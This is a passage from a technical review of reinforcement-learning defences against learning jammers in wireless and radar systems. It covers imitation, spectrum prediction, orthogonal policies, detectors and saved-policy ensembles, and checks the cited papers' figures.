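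A jammer that uses a different method could still break the link. If a jammer sweeps through the channels in order, its attacks don't depend on the victim's habits, so a copy trained on those habits can't predict which channel it will attack next. A jammer that waits for a transmission before it attacks doesn't need to predict the victim at all. In both cases, the victim's decision to keep or abandon its first choice would be unrelated to the actual threat.

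The radio also has to train the imitation before the attack, while its own behaviour is still normal. If it waited until its accuracy had collapsed, the imitation would learn from erratic choices. Wang and colleagues' real jammer stops learning during the attack for the same reason. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether an attack is likely enough to justify a second pair of networks, and has to retrain them whenever the channels change.

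### Copying the jammer from what it does

The imitation attacker learns to jam without observing the jammer. In opponent modelling, by contrast, an agent observes its opponent and builds a model of how the opponent chooses its actions. *Know Thy Enemy* (2022) applied this to channel access under jamming. The user learns the jammer's policy by imitation learning, training a network to reproduce recorded decisions. Separately, a variant of the DQN called a minimax DQN estimates how well each of the user's actions turns out. The user combines the two to pick its best response to how it expects the jammer to act.

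*Know Thy Enemy* argues against playing a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium play guarantees a player the game's value, but the paper calls it overcautious when the jammer plays imperfectly, because a user that knows the jammer's mistakes can exploit them. In the paper's simulations, opponent modelling had a 30% higher success rate than both equilibrium play and a DRL agent that treated the jammer as part of the environment.

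A user who relies on predicting the jammer gives up the guarantee. A best response to the jammer's current behaviour can be a very bad response once that behaviour changes, as the 10% in the table above illustrates. How much this matters depends on how fast the jammer changes compared with the user's model of it.

### Predicting the spectrum instead

Opponent modelling also needs data that a radio may not have. In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) object that existing methods assume the user knows all of the jammer's possible actions, and even which one the jammer took at each step. Their method predicts how much power will appear on each channel without identifying its source.

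The simulated band is 20 MHz wide and has ten channels. The user may change channel every 10 milliseconds, a period the paper calls a hop. Its receiver measures the whole band every millisecond and keeps the last 200 measurements as an image, with time along one side and frequency along the other. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for pictures, extracts features from this image and passes them to two branches. One is a DQN that estimates the long-run reward of each channel. The other predicts ten numbers, the power on each channel during the coming hop. The user then chooses the channel with the highest score

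$$\frac{Q(S_n, a)}{10^{\,\hat{c}_n(a)/10}},$$

where $S_n$ is the image, $Q(S_n, a)$ is the estimated reward of channel $a$, and $\hat{c}_n(a)$ is the predicted power in decibels. A channel on which the network expects ten times as much power gets a tenth of the score.

The prediction speeds up learning because the predictor can compare its forecast with the measured power on all ten channels after every hop, while the DQN gets feedback only on the channel it used. The predictor trains on only the latest 256 hops, so a jammer's earlier behaviour drops out of its training data after about two and a half seconds.

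Zhang and colleagues first switched off the learning jammer, leaving only one with a fixed pattern, such as a sweep. Pseudo-random hopping achieved about 65% of the possible throughput, and an ordinary DQN achieved 97%. A user with spectrum prediction came close to 100% and needed about 80% fewer training episodes than the DQN.

In the main experiment two jammers attacked together. One swept the band at 500 MHz per second, which takes it from end to end in four hops. The other was a DRL agent that blocked three neighbouring channels at a time with a hundred times the user's transmission power. It earned +1 when it overheard the receiver report a failure and −1 when it overheard a success, and it updated its policy a tenth as often as the user did. The researchers compared their method with four others: 

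- frequency hopping in a preset sequence
- a DQN that treats the jammer as part of the environment
- equilibrium play, learned with a minimax Q-network
- the opponent modelling of *Know Thy Enemy*

Spectrum prediction did about 10% better than equilibrium play and the plain DQN, which performed equally well. It did about as well as opponent modelling, without seeing the jammer's actions, and cut the number of training episodes by up to 70%. Each curve averages only five runs. In this simulation, the same kind of opponent modelling as in the earlier paper beat equilibrium play by only about 10%, compared with that paper's 30%.

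Most of the method's advantage seems to come from the forecast. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the DQN and always chose the channel with the lowest predicted power, the user did somewhat worse than with the full method but better than with an older opponent-modelling agent, which used its model of the jammer only to improve the DQN's estimates. This fits their discount factor of 0.1, which makes the next hop count only a tenth as much as the present one and leaves a DQN little long-run planning to do.

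### How far beyond the equilibrium?

The most informative result is that throughput fell from about 95% against a learning jammer that never updated its policy to 70% against one that updated as often as the user. Zhang's group sum up their approach as learning faster than the jammer, and the drop shows how much throughput the user loses without that advantage.

The paper describes 70% as much higher than the equilibrium approach achieves, but a calculation like the one for the sixteen-channel band suggests otherwise. Against the learning jammer alone, a user who picks channel 1, 4, 7 or 10 with equal probability succeeds at least 75% of the time, because no block of three neighbouring channels contains more than one of them. The jammer can hold the user to exactly 75% by choosing evenly among four blocks that together cover the band. The sweeping jammer is predictable, but it leaves the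 user fewer channels. If it spoils three neighbouring channels in each hop, the learning jammer needs only three blocks to cover the rest, and the guaranteed success rate falls to two thirds. If it spoils four, the rate is between a half and two thirds.

So true equilibrium play should guarantee a throughput not far below the 70% that spectrum prediction achieved against the fastest jammer. This simplified calculation ignores fading and is not in the paper. If it is roughly right, either the trained equilibrium baseline fell well short of the true equilibrium, or conditions in the simulation were harsher than the calculation assumes. Either way, most of the advantage over the guaranteed rate came from the jammer learning slowly.

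These percentages aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 90%. In the 2025 simulation, every channel works unless someone jams it, so even blind hopping does reasonably well, whereas in the sixteen-channel band, fourteen channels fail regardless of the jammer. The 2025 receiver also measures the whole band continuously. Wang's victim learns the state of only one channel per slot and couldn't train a spectrum predictor from that record.

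### Prediction with a mathematical guarantee

None of these simulations proves that a prediction will keep working. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) derive such guarantees for a radar that changes frequency to escape a jammer. Each radar pulse has four parts, each using one of three frequencies, so there are 81 possible pulses. The jammer picks its frequencies in the same way. After each pulse, the radar works out from the echo which frequencies the jammer used.

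This last step removes an obstacle that also stood in the way of Balcan, Blum and Chen's learning method, which needs to know the loss of every action. Once the radar knows where the jammer was, it can calculate how each of the 81 pulses would have fared, including the 80 it didn't send. It then updates the probability $x_n(a)$ of every pulse $a$ at once:

$$x_{n+1}(a) \propto x_n(a)\,e^{-\eta\,\hat{\ell}_n(a)}.$$

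Here $\hat{\ell}_n(a)$ is the calculated loss, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets how fast the radar learns. The radar's total loss over $N$ pulses then exceeds that of the best fixed set of probabilities by at most about $2\sqrt{N \ln 81}$, whatever the jammer does. This bound ignores a small term for measurement error. After 1,800 pulses, which take less than two seconds at the simulated rate, the average excess per pulse is below 0.1.

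The best fixed probabilities may still be poor against a jammer that reacts to what the radar has just done. A second version therefore counts what the jammer did after each recent sequence of moves and prepares a separate strategy for each sequence. Its guarantee is stronger because it compares the radar with the best choice in every round, but the bound grows to about $2\sqrt{N\,|\mathcal{H}| \ln 81}$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible sequences. Even if only the last round matters, there are at least 81 × 81 = 6,561 sequences, and the bound guarantees an average excess below 0.1 only after about 11.5 million pulses, or more than three hours.

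In simulation it learned much faster than that. Against a jammer that always drew from the same three patterns, its average excess was below 0.001 after 10,000 pulses. The first version was at about 0.1, while a DQN and Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that learns only from the action it took, were still near 0.7. However, this jammer never changed its habits, which is the easiest case for a method that counts them.

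The stronger guarantee also holds only if the jammer follows a fixed rule. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that policies trained against jammers with fixed behaviour fail when a more sophisticated jammer adapts to the transmitter. Wang's jammer does adapt, so the counts would combine its old behaviour with its new behaviour. Zhang's group cite one approach that models how the jammer learns, so that the user can allow for the jammer's next update as well as its present policy.

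A good copy of a jammer can also be used to attack it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate of a DRL jammer from recordings of its behaviour. The radar uses the surrogate to calculate small changes to its own pulses, within the limits of the hardware, that make the jammer's network choose badly. This is transferability in the original sense, since changes computed against the copy have to work against the real jammer. According to the abstract, they did so in simulation and improved the radar's detection of targets, but it gives no figures.

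## Switching between orthogonal policies, and using them to detect an attack

The imitation defence works only if the jammer tries to predict the victim in much the same way as the victim's copy of the jammer does. The third defence in Wang and colleagues' preprint assumes nothing about the attacker. Before any attack, the victim trains two policies that switch between channels in different ways. Once the jammer has learned one policy, the victim switches to the other, which makes most of what the jammer has learned useless. In the 2020 simulations, this raised the victim's average accuracy from 14% to about 52%, well short of the 90% that the imitation defence reached. The two policies can also help the victim find out whether someone is jamming it or the channels have changed.

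### Counting the moves that two policies share

Wang and colleagues compare policies by their successful moves. If the victim gets a message through on channel $a$ and another on channel $b$ exactly $\tau$ slots later, it has made a successful move from $a$ to $b$ at lag $\tau$. For each lag, a 16 × 16 transition matrix records how often each successful move occurs, with a row for each of the band's sixteen starting channels and a column for each destination.

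For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with matrices $M_{\pi_1\tau}$ and $M_{\pi_2\tau}$, the normalised correlation at lag $\tau$ is

$$R(\pi_1,\pi_2,\tau)=\frac{\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_1\tau}[a,b]\;M_{\pi_2\tau}[a,b]}{\Big(\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_1\tau}[a,b]\Big)\Big(\sum_{a,b}M_{\pi_2\tau}[a,b]\Big)}.$$

Wang and colleagues call two policies orthogonal if a successful move drawn at random from one policy's record has a negligible probability of being the same as one drawn from the other's.

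On a band of four channels where every transmission succeeds, a policy that cycles through the channels in the order 1-2-3-4 makes four different moves (1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→1), each a quarter of the time. Its correlation with itself is therefore 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.25. The cycle 1-3-2-4 shares only the move 4→1 with the first, so their correlation is ¼ × ¼ = 0.0625. The reverse cycle, 1-4-3-2, shares no moves with the first, so their correlation is 0.

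The highest possible value here is 0.25, not 1, because the measure depends on how many different moves a policy makes. A policy that cycles through sixteen channels has a correlation of 0.0625 with itself, so a small correlation means little until it is compared with that value. The preprint shows the matrices of its two trained policies as images but gives no correlation for them.

The choice of lag matters too. This table compares the cycle 1-2-3-4 with the same three cycles at longer lags.

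| Compared with | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-4 (itself) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1-3-2-4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1-4-3-2 (the reverse) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

At lag 2, the reverse cycle matches the original, because two steps forward and two steps back lead to the same place in a ring of four. A jammer that used the victim's channel from two slots ago could predict both cycles.

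### How different can two good policies be?

In the sixteen-channel band, a policy succeeds only if it follows the channel pattern, which limits how much two good policies can differ. Suppose, as an example not taken from the preprint, that channels 1 and 9 are good together, then 2 and 10, and so on up to 8 and 16, after which the order repeats. One policy moves up one channel per slot, using channels 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Another moves up nine, wrapping from 16 back to 1, so it uses channels 1, 10, 3, 12 and so on. Both use all sixteen channels and succeed whenever the pattern advances, but they share no moves at lag 1. The victim could therefore, in principle, have two policies that are orthogonal at this lag without losing accuracy.

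After two slots, however, both policies have moved up two channels, since 9 + 9 = 18 is two more than a full round. At lag 2 they are almost identical. This is unavoidable with two good channels per slot. Only two channels can successfully follow any given channel, so if one policy takes the first, the other must take the second, and these differences cancel out over two slots. Two policies that use every channel can be orthogonal at all lags only if at least one of them passes up good channels. A third orthogonal policy would have no successful moves left.

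### Training each policy away from the other

Wang and colleagues start with two copies of the trained victim. They train one copy for a while, then run it briefly without random channel choices ($\epsilon$ = 0) and record its matrices. They then train the other copy to differ from it, and keep alternating. During training, a policy picks a random channel in 90% of slots ($\epsilon$ = 0.9), with probabilities that favour the moves the other policy rarely makes.

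When policy 1 is in training, the victim looks up the channel $a(\tau)$ that policy 1 used $\tau$ slots ago and finds the row for that channel in policy 2's matrix. Each possible next channel $b$ then gets the probability

$$p_\tau(b)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{M_{\pi_2\tau}[a(\tau),b]+1}.$$

In a four-channel band, suppose policy 2 has moved from channel 1 to channel 2 nine times and has never made any other choice after channel 1. If policy 1 has just used channel 1, channel 2 has a weight of 1/10 and the other three channels have a weight of 1 each. After scaling, channel 2 has a probability of 3.2% and the others have 32.3% each.

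The victim then combines the lags:

$$P(b)\;\propto\;\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{N}+\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\varrho^{\,\tau-1}\,\eta_\tau\left(p_\tau(b)-\frac{1}{N}\right)\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of channels and $T$ the longest lag. The decay factor $\varrho$, which lies between 0 and 1, gives longer lags less weight. If it were 0.5, lags 1, 2 and 3 would have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The factor $\eta_\tau$ is 1.5 if the transmission $\tau$ slots ago succeeded and −0.5 if it failed.

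With only lag 1 in the example, a success on channel 1 gives channel 2 a weight of 0.25 + 1.5 × (0.032 − 0.25), or about −0.08. The victim replaces this with zero, so under policy 1 it never explores the move that policy 2 favours. After a failure the second term changes sign, and channel 2 becomes the most likely choice at 36%, against 21% for each of the others. The preprint does not explain this reversal, which does not harm orthogonality because a move that begins with a failure never enters the matrices.

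These probabilities affect only which moves policy 1 tries. It still learns from the reward, so it keeps the unusual moves that succeed and drops the others. The decay is probably important in this band, because two accurate policies can't differ at every lag, and weighting long lags as heavily as short ones would push both policies harder towards bad channels.

The procedure so far has a flaw, because the easiest way for two policies to share no moves is to share no channels. In the sixteen-channel illustration, one policy could circle through channels 1 to 8 and the other through 9 to 16. Their correlation would be zero at every lag, but a jammer could beat both with a single list of moves (after 1 comes 2, after 9 comes 10, and so on) without knowing which policy the victim had loaded. If both policies use all the channels, the victim may go from channel 1 to either 2 or 10, and a jammer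 that knows only the last channel has to guess.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a regularising term, $\beta\,p_{\text{reg}}(b)$, inside the braces. The array $p_{\text{reg}}$ holds the number of successes policy 2 had on each channel when its matrices were last recorded, and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The term steers policy 1 towards the channels that policy 2 uses without forcing it to use them. It also allows a higher learning rate, and so faster training, because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on one channel.

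The preprint gives no values for $\beta$, $\varrho$, $T$ or the length of the training periods, so another group could follow the method but not repeat the experiment exactly. A working radio would also lose most of its messages during training, because a policy with $\epsilon$ = 0.9 succeeds in only about a fifth of slots if the random picks do no better than chance. The operator would therefore need a simulator or some idle time, and would have to train both policies again whenever the channels changed.

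### Accuracy with and without a jammer

The two trained policies looked somewhat like the pair in the illustration. Policy 1 mostly moved between neighbouring channel numbers, while policy 2 mostly skipped the neighbours. Without a jammer, accuracy was 80.5% for policy 1, 71.5% for policy 2 and about 95% for the original policy. Some of this loss may come from requiring the policies to differ at several lags, though training with so much exploration could also be responsible. Wang and colleagues advise using the original policy whenever there is no attack.

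Under attack, the victim checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and loads the other policy if accuracy is below a threshold, for example 40%. Its average accuracy was about 52%. The preprint gives 50% in its conclusion and, in the part on detection, reports that accuracy fluctuated around 55% as soon as the attack started, but these differences are too small to matter.

A victim that spent equal time on each policy would average 76% with no jammer. On that assumption, the jammer lowered the defended victim's performance by about 24 percentage points, compared with more than 70 for the undefended victim. About half of the defended victim's failures therefore come from the policies themselves. Better-trained policies might avoid some of these failures, since the illustration shows that two policies that differ only at lag 1 can reach 95%.

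Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how slowly the jammer adapts. It begins each cycle with what it learned from the original victim, which was closer to policy 1 than to policy 2, and the two policies share so few moves that it can't quickly regain a high hit rate. But even a jammer that never adapted would sometimes hit. If it kept to the route 1, 2, 3, 4 while the victim followed 1, 10, 3, 12, it would hit the victim in every second slot.

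Some of the 52% may also come from slots in which the jammer had withdrawn. If the jammer was silent half the time and the victim averaged 76% in those slots, the victim's accuracy during jamming would be 28%. The true figure could be well above that.

The pair scores about 19 points lower than the original policy when there is no attack and about 38 points higher when there is one. Keeping the pair loaded permanently would therefore improve a radio's overall score only if the jammer were active more than about a third of the time. Most radios are unlikely to be jammed that often, so they need a way to decide when to load the pair.

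The defence may also be hard to apply to less orderly channels. In the group's 2021 follow-up, signal strength varies over time and several users share the band. Wang and colleagues write that there is no guarantee that several orthogonal policies will each find good idle channels under these conditions. Instead of requiring orthogonality, they looked for saved policies with the lowest correlation.

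### Could a jammer learn both policies?

The preprint did not test a jammer that had learned about both policies. Its jammer lost what it had learned about policy 2 each time it reloaded its original policy.

An attacker who expected this defence could save a separate policy for use against each of the victim's two policies, and switch when the victim does. The low correlation between the victim's policies makes it hard to carry knowledge over from one to the other, but it should also make them easy to tell apart. They share almost no moves, so a jammer that correctly guesses the victim's channel in two successive slots has usually identified the policy in use.

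The victim would then respond too slowly, because it checks its accuracy only once every 2,000 slots. If the jammer needed 100 slots to recognise the policy and hit every transmission after that, the victim's accuracy would average 76% for 100 slots and 0% for the next 1,900, or about 4% overall. Loading the other policy at the next check would restore its accuracy for only another 100 slots. This is a worst case, because a real jammer would sometimes miss and would first have to learn both policies. The victim uses them only under attack, so the jammer would have to learn them during its attacks or train against a copy of the radio beforehand.

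Switching more often, and at random, would help. With the two ideal routes from the illustration, a victim that picked either policy with equal probability in every slot would choose evenly between the two good channels, which guarantees up to 47.5% even if the jammer can predict both policies perfectly. Trained networks might perform worse, however. Each policy chooses from the last sixteen results, and it learned to do so from records made mostly under its own control or during random exploration. A record that mixes both policies' moves could make it choose badly. The simplest useful experiment would be to vary the switching interval from 2,000 slots down to one and find where accuracy peaks against a jammer trained on both policies.

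### A jammer or a new channel order

All the defence tests described so far assume that a sudden drop in accuracy means an attack. But accuracy also drops when the channels start to follow a new order. The radio then has to retrain its network on that order, which takes a long time, and a defence only hinders the retraining.

Wang and colleagues simulated such a change by shuffling the order of the sixteen channels at slot 2,000, with no jammer present. They ran the experiment once with the orthogonal policies and once with the imitation defence.

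| Defence in use | When jamming starts | When the channel order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal policies | Accuracy fluctuates around 55% and stays above 20% | Accuracy falls almost to zero at once |
| Imitation attacker | Accuracy drops, then recovers to about 90% | Accuracy drops, then recovers to about 90% |

The imitation defence reaches the same result in either case, so it is no use as a detector. After the change, it also recovered more slowly and less steadily than a radio with no defence, because imitation kept interfering with relearning.

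If the victim suddenly switches to an orthogonal policy, a jammer that has learned its attack misses more often, because the attack depends on the victim's behaviour. Switching doesn't help if the channel order has changed, because that order doesn't depend on what the victim does, and the victim learned both policies on the old order.

This doesn't fully explain the fall almost to zero. A radio that stayed on any one channel would still succeed in 12.5% of slots, so the two policies must have done worse than that for a while. The preprint gives no reason, so the size of the gap between the two cases may partly depend on this particular shuffle or these particular networks.

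### The combined procedure and its gaps

Wang and colleagues combine the two defences into one procedure. When accuracy drops, the radio first loads the orthogonal policies. If accuracy recovers and fluctuates, the radio treats this as proof of an attack and switches to the imitation defence for better protection. If accuracy stays down, the radio treats this as a change in the channels and retrains with no defence.

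In the run shown, the attack began at slot 2,000 and the radio switched to the imitation defence at slot 10,000. The diagnosis took 8,000 slots, enough for four of the regular checks, which seems longer than necessary. At the lowest accuracy seen under jamming, the radio would still get about 20 messages through in 100 slots, compared with hardly any after the shuffle. A few hundred slots might therefore be enough to tell the cases apart, and the radio could use the slots saved to defend itself at up to 90% accuracy or to relearn the channels. The preprint gives no rule for how long to wait or how high accuracy has to climb.

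It also tests only one, rather drastic, kind of change. A milder change could easily be mistaken for an attack. If two channels swapped places in the order, most of the victim's moves would still work, and accuracy would probably stay well above 20%. If the order stayed the same but the pattern advanced in only half of the slots instead of 95%, even the two-line rule, which follows the correct order, would succeed just 50% of the time, almost exactly as often as the orthogonal policies do under jamming. The radio would then switch to the imitation defence when it should be retraining, although this might do little harm, since that defence also recovered from the full shuffle.

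The opposite mistake, treating an attack as a new channel order, is more dangerous. If a jammer pushed accuracy almost to zero, the radio would retrain without a defence during the attack. A group of jammers that blocks both good channels could reduce accuracy this far, and so could a single jammer that had learned both policies. The procedure is therefore least reliable against the strongest attackers, and an attacker that knew about it would have a good reason to jam as hard as possible during the test.

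A change and an attack could also happen at the same time, either by chance or because the jammer waits until the radio is already performing poorly. The preprint has no such experiment. The orthogonal policies' accuracy would presumably be near zero, as it was after the shuffle alone, and the procedure would again end in retraining without a defence.

The preprint also does not report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the radio would diagnose an attack when there is none, or a rate of missed attacks. Measuring either would require many runs with different shuffles and jammers, and the preprint shows a single curve for each case. The curves show that the two situations can look very different, which makes the test worth developing, but they do not show how often it would be right.

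### Detectors that measure the signal

Wang's radio can use only its own successes and failures, whereas most jamming detectors use measurements of the radio signal, and some run on real equipment. For *JamShield*, Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues (2025) set up a Wi-Fi network in an 80 m² space and attacked it with a software-defined radio. They recorded 40 measurements from several layers of the network every half second, then kept the 20 most informative. Their data contain 29,896 harmless records and just under 10,000 from attacks. The system chooses among six standard classification methods and looks for a better one if its sensitivity (the share of attacks it catches) falls below a threshold of 90% to 92.5%, depending on the method.

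Panitsas and colleagues report better detection and fewer false alarms than earlier detectors. But of their three jammers, one transmits constantly, one at random intervals, and one whenever it senses enough energy on the channel. None of them learns, so the results can't show how the system would do against an attacker that changes its behaviour to avoid detection.

Detectors built on statistical theory can have an advantage over the orthogonal-policy test. *Cooperative Jamming Detection Using Low-Rank Structure of Received Signal Matrix* (2025) uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the received signals are explained with a jammer present and with none. The method needs no training data. The paper also derives the probability of a false alarm, so an operator can set the detection threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

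*Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) is the closest recent match to Wang's problem, because it tests a detector against a jammer that learns. "Zero-day" means that the detector has not met this form of attack before. In the simulation, two radios share 64 channels. The receiver measures the energy on every channel in every slot, and collects the measurements from 100 slots into a frame. A neural network condenses each frame into a short list of numbers that shows how close the frame is to the kinds the detector already knows, which are normal traffic and three simple types of jamming.

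The detector makes two slightly altered copies of each frame, one shifted in time and one with added noise, and checks whether each copy is close enough to a known class. If both are close to the same class, the detector assigns the frame to it. If both are too far from every known class, it creates a new class of attack. If the results for the two copies differ, it leaves its classes unchanged. The detector can therefore add classes for new forms of jamming during operation, without anyone setting their number in advance.

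The jammer tries to avoid detection. When the receiver detects an attack, the two radios hop to another channel. The jammer infers that it has been detected when the transmitter's signal disappears from the channel it is watching. Its reward is the share of messages it destroys minus a penalty for each inferred detection, which Wang's jammer doesn't have. A jammer like this one might also notice when the victim loads its orthogonal policies, and could use that as a sign that the test has begun.

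The detector found 86% to 92% of this jammer's attacks, depending on the signal strength, while an existing method for detecting unfamiliar attacks found 68% to 76%. With the new detector, the penalties outweighed the damage the jammer did, so its average reward was negative at every signal strength tested, whereas its average reward was positive with the existing method.

Aissou and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for their detector, which makes its 86% to 92% detection rate hard to judge, because a detector that raised the alarm on every frame would find every attack. For illustration, a false-alarm rate of even 5% per frame would mean a false alarm about every 2,000 slots. Their detector also uses much more information than Wang's victim has. It needs a receiver that can watch all 64 channels at once, whereas the orthogonal-policy test needs only a record of which messages got through.

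Their experiments don't include a harmless change in the channels either. They treat every class that the detector discovers during operation as a new jamming strategy, so an unfamiliar but harmless pattern of use could trigger a false alarm. A fair comparison with the orthogonal policies would test both methods on the same mixture of attacks, reshuffled channels and slower patterns, and count each kind of mistake.

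## Retraining and policy ensembles when several users share the channels

The two orthogonal policies came from a band with a fixed channel order, where the victim could train before any attack. On less predictable channels, a radio may have to retrain while the jammer is already transmitting. Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this with two users and found that it can leave hardly anyone transmitting. To fix this, they saved copies of the users' network during retraining and rotated through the copies that differed most. In other studies, radios have retrained quickly and well, but mostly against jammers that do not learn.

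### Two links and four fading channels

The simulated network has four channels and two links, each link with its own transmitter and receiver. Channel strength varies by degree, rather than being just good or bad, and drifts over time differently for each link. Two transmitters on the same channel interfere with each other. In every slot, a transmitter either picks one of four channels and one of five power levels or stays silent, which gives it 21 possible actions.

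The users try to maximise the sum rate, the total data rate of both links:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{S_k}{I_k+\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $S_k$ is the strength of link $k$'s signal at its receiver, $I_k$ is the interference there and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. A signal 6.3 times as strong as the noise gives a rate of 2.9. If a jammer's signal arrives at the same strength as the link's signal, the rate drops to 0.9, so jamming in this model slows a link without necessarily stopping it.

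A central unit trains one DQN for both users, for 500,000 slots on data from both links, and then gives each transmitter a copy. The copies do not learn any further, and each transmitter bases its choices on its own record of rates and power levels. Without a jammer, the transmitters reached a sum rate of about 8.4.

### A jammer that listens in single slots

The jammer is a DQN with the same structure as the victims'. It blocks two of the four channels at full power, so it chooses among only six pairs. It intercepts the receivers' feedback and receives the sum rate after every slot. While it attacks, its reward is the negative of that rate. It can't sense the channels while jamming, so it doesn't directly observe which ones the victims used.

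The jammer sometimes spends a slot listening to find out which channels the victims are using. It measures the power on all four channels and takes the two strongest as the victims' likely choice. It then stores this pair as if it had jammed those channels and received a reward of 0. Attacking earns a negative reward whenever any data gets through, so a reward of 0 is better than the jammer usually gets, and its network learns to pick this pair when a similar record comes up again. However, a listening slot leaves zeros in the record the jammer bases its choices on, so it never listens twice in a row.

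The jammer's probability of listening falls from 0.25 to 0.025 over 20,000 training slots, so it listens in about 2,400 of them. It listens far less than the stop-retrain-attack jammer of 2020, but measures the whole band each time.

After those 20,000 slots, the sum rate was below 1.5. Wang and colleagues compared the trained jammer with an ideal jammer, which always picks the victims' channels, and with one that picks two channels at random. The trained jammer did almost as much damage as the ideal one and much more than the random one.

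The sum rate under random jamming is about 5, by a rough estimate that is not in the paper. If the victims use two different channels, jamming a random pair of channels hits each victim half the time. The sum rate is 8.4 when both escape and about 1.5 when both are hit, which averages to about 5. This is also roughly the most that any defence can guarantee, because the attacker can always jam at random.

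The jammer needed 4% of the victims' training time, but it had an easier task, with six actions to choose from instead of each user's 21. The victims had also stopped learning, unlike the victim in the 2020 preprint.

### Why retraining ended in silence

The attack began at slot 50,000, and the central unit started retraining the users' network at slot 100,000. The sum rate began to oscillate, then collapsed after slot 600,000 because the network chose "no transmission" much more often than any channel.

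Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the attack changes the rewards. The jammer leaves only two channels free, and which two depends on what it has learned about the users. A free channel may also be weak or already in use by the other user. The highest rewards may therefore come from slots in which only one user transmits, and the silent user receives those rewards too because the reward is the sum rate.

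Suppose, with invented numbers, that a link has a rate of 4 when it is alone on a free channel and 0.7 when it is jammed or shares its channel. The first user is on a free channel. The sum rate is 4 if the second user stays silent, 4.7 if it transmits on a jammed channel, and 1.4 if it transmits on the first user's channel. As long as the second user can't find the other free channel, silence is the better choice once more than about a fifth of its transmissions would collide with the first user's. Both users run the same network, so both learn to stay silent, and then nobody transmits.

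This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. A simple check would be to retrain without the silent option, or to reward each user for its own rate. If the collapse still happened, shared credit would not be the main cause.

It is hard to predict when the collapse will happen. It happened after about 500,000 slots of retraining in one run and 1.45 million in another, and the researchers attribute the difference to the network's random starting values. An operator therefore can't set a safe limit on retraining in advance.

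Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation*, showed that a network which adapts to a new jamming pattern can also forget the patterns it had already learned. A jammer could exploit this by returning to an old pattern. Their remedy builds on PackNet, a method that reserves part of a network's connections for each task and trains only the remainder on the next one. They report better results than with standard DRL, though the abstract gives no figures.

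### Eight saved networks in rotation

The 2021 defence instead keeps old policies by saving whole networks. During 1.45 million slots of retraining under attack, the central unit saved a copy about every 20,000 slots, for a total of 72. It compared the copies by transition correlation, as in the work on orthogonal policies, but counted moves separately for different sum rates. It then selected the eight copies that had least in common with the rest.

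Unlike the 2020 measure, this one does not divide by the total number of moves. A network that rarely transmits would have small counts, and therefore a low correlation with every other network, without being useful. Wang and colleagues avoided choosing such copies by considering only the first 65, which came before the collapse.

Each user receives all eight networks and loads them one after another. A full round takes 720,000 slots, so each network runs for 90,000. During that time it keeps learning from the user's own data, but the user replaces it long before it is likely to collapse. When its turn comes again, the user reloads the saved version. The rotation no longer needs the central unit.

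With this defence, the sum rate under the trained jammer averaged more than 5, which was higher than under a jammer that picks channels at random. An attacker who noticed this could switch to random jamming and lower the sum rate to about 5, still well below the 8.4 the victims had before the attack but far above 1.5.

The defence takes a long time to prepare. Collecting the networks took nearly three times as long as the victims' original training and more than 70 times as long as the jammer's training. If a slot lasts 20 milliseconds, as the fading settings suggest, the retraining took eight hours and the jammer's training less than seven minutes. The links perform badly during those eight hours, yet the central unit needs data from both of them. The networks also come from a single contest with one jammer on one set of channels, so the operator might have to repeat the process if the jammer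 or the channels changed much.

It is also unclear why the defence worked. The sum rate rose sharply only at about slot 2.4 million, shortly after the second round began. Wang and colleagues conclude that the jammer could hardly learn from the victims any more. But the users were loading the same eight networks again in the second round, so a jammer that had retained anything useful should have done better than in the first. The late rise suggests that the jammer's own network had deteriorated after more than two million slots of changing targets.

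Another of their runs supports the same conclusion. The jammer's network collapsed at slot 2 million, after which the jammer rarely picked the victims' channels and the sum rate rose sharply. The researchers treat this as a special case caused by poor starting values, though they saw it only against the ensemble. They do not report how many runs they made, so readers cannot tell how rare the collapse was.

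If the defence works by reducing the jammer network's ability to learn, the attacker can easily counter it by starting a fresh network whenever the sum rate jumps. If 20,000 slots are enough to learn each of the eight policies, as they were for the original one, and the sum rate averages 6 during that time and 1.5 for the remaining 70,000 slots, the overall average is 2.5, half of what the ensemble achieved. The jammer might need longer because the victims now learn as they go. But it could also save a network for each of the eight policies, as it could against the two orthogonal ones. The study tried only one speed of rotation.

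### Jammers that follow fixed rules

Relearning looks much more promising in Sagduyu and colleagues' 2025 simulations. To save energy, their reactive jammer raises its sensing threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 after a slot in which it transmitted, then lowers it again after a quiet slot. The radio doesn't know either threshold. In the simplest version, the radio uses one channel and picks one of 101 power levels, knowing only whether its last transmission was jammed.

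The jammer moved every 5,000 training episodes of 200 slots each, which changed the strength of the radio signal it received. When it moved closer, jamming became much more frequent and the data rate dropped suddenly. The radio then learned to transmit at lower power and recovered within a few episodes. Over all 20,000 episodes, its reported total reward was 36,552, compared with 429 for a radio that always used full power. These totals correspond to average rates of 1.83 and 0.02 per slot.

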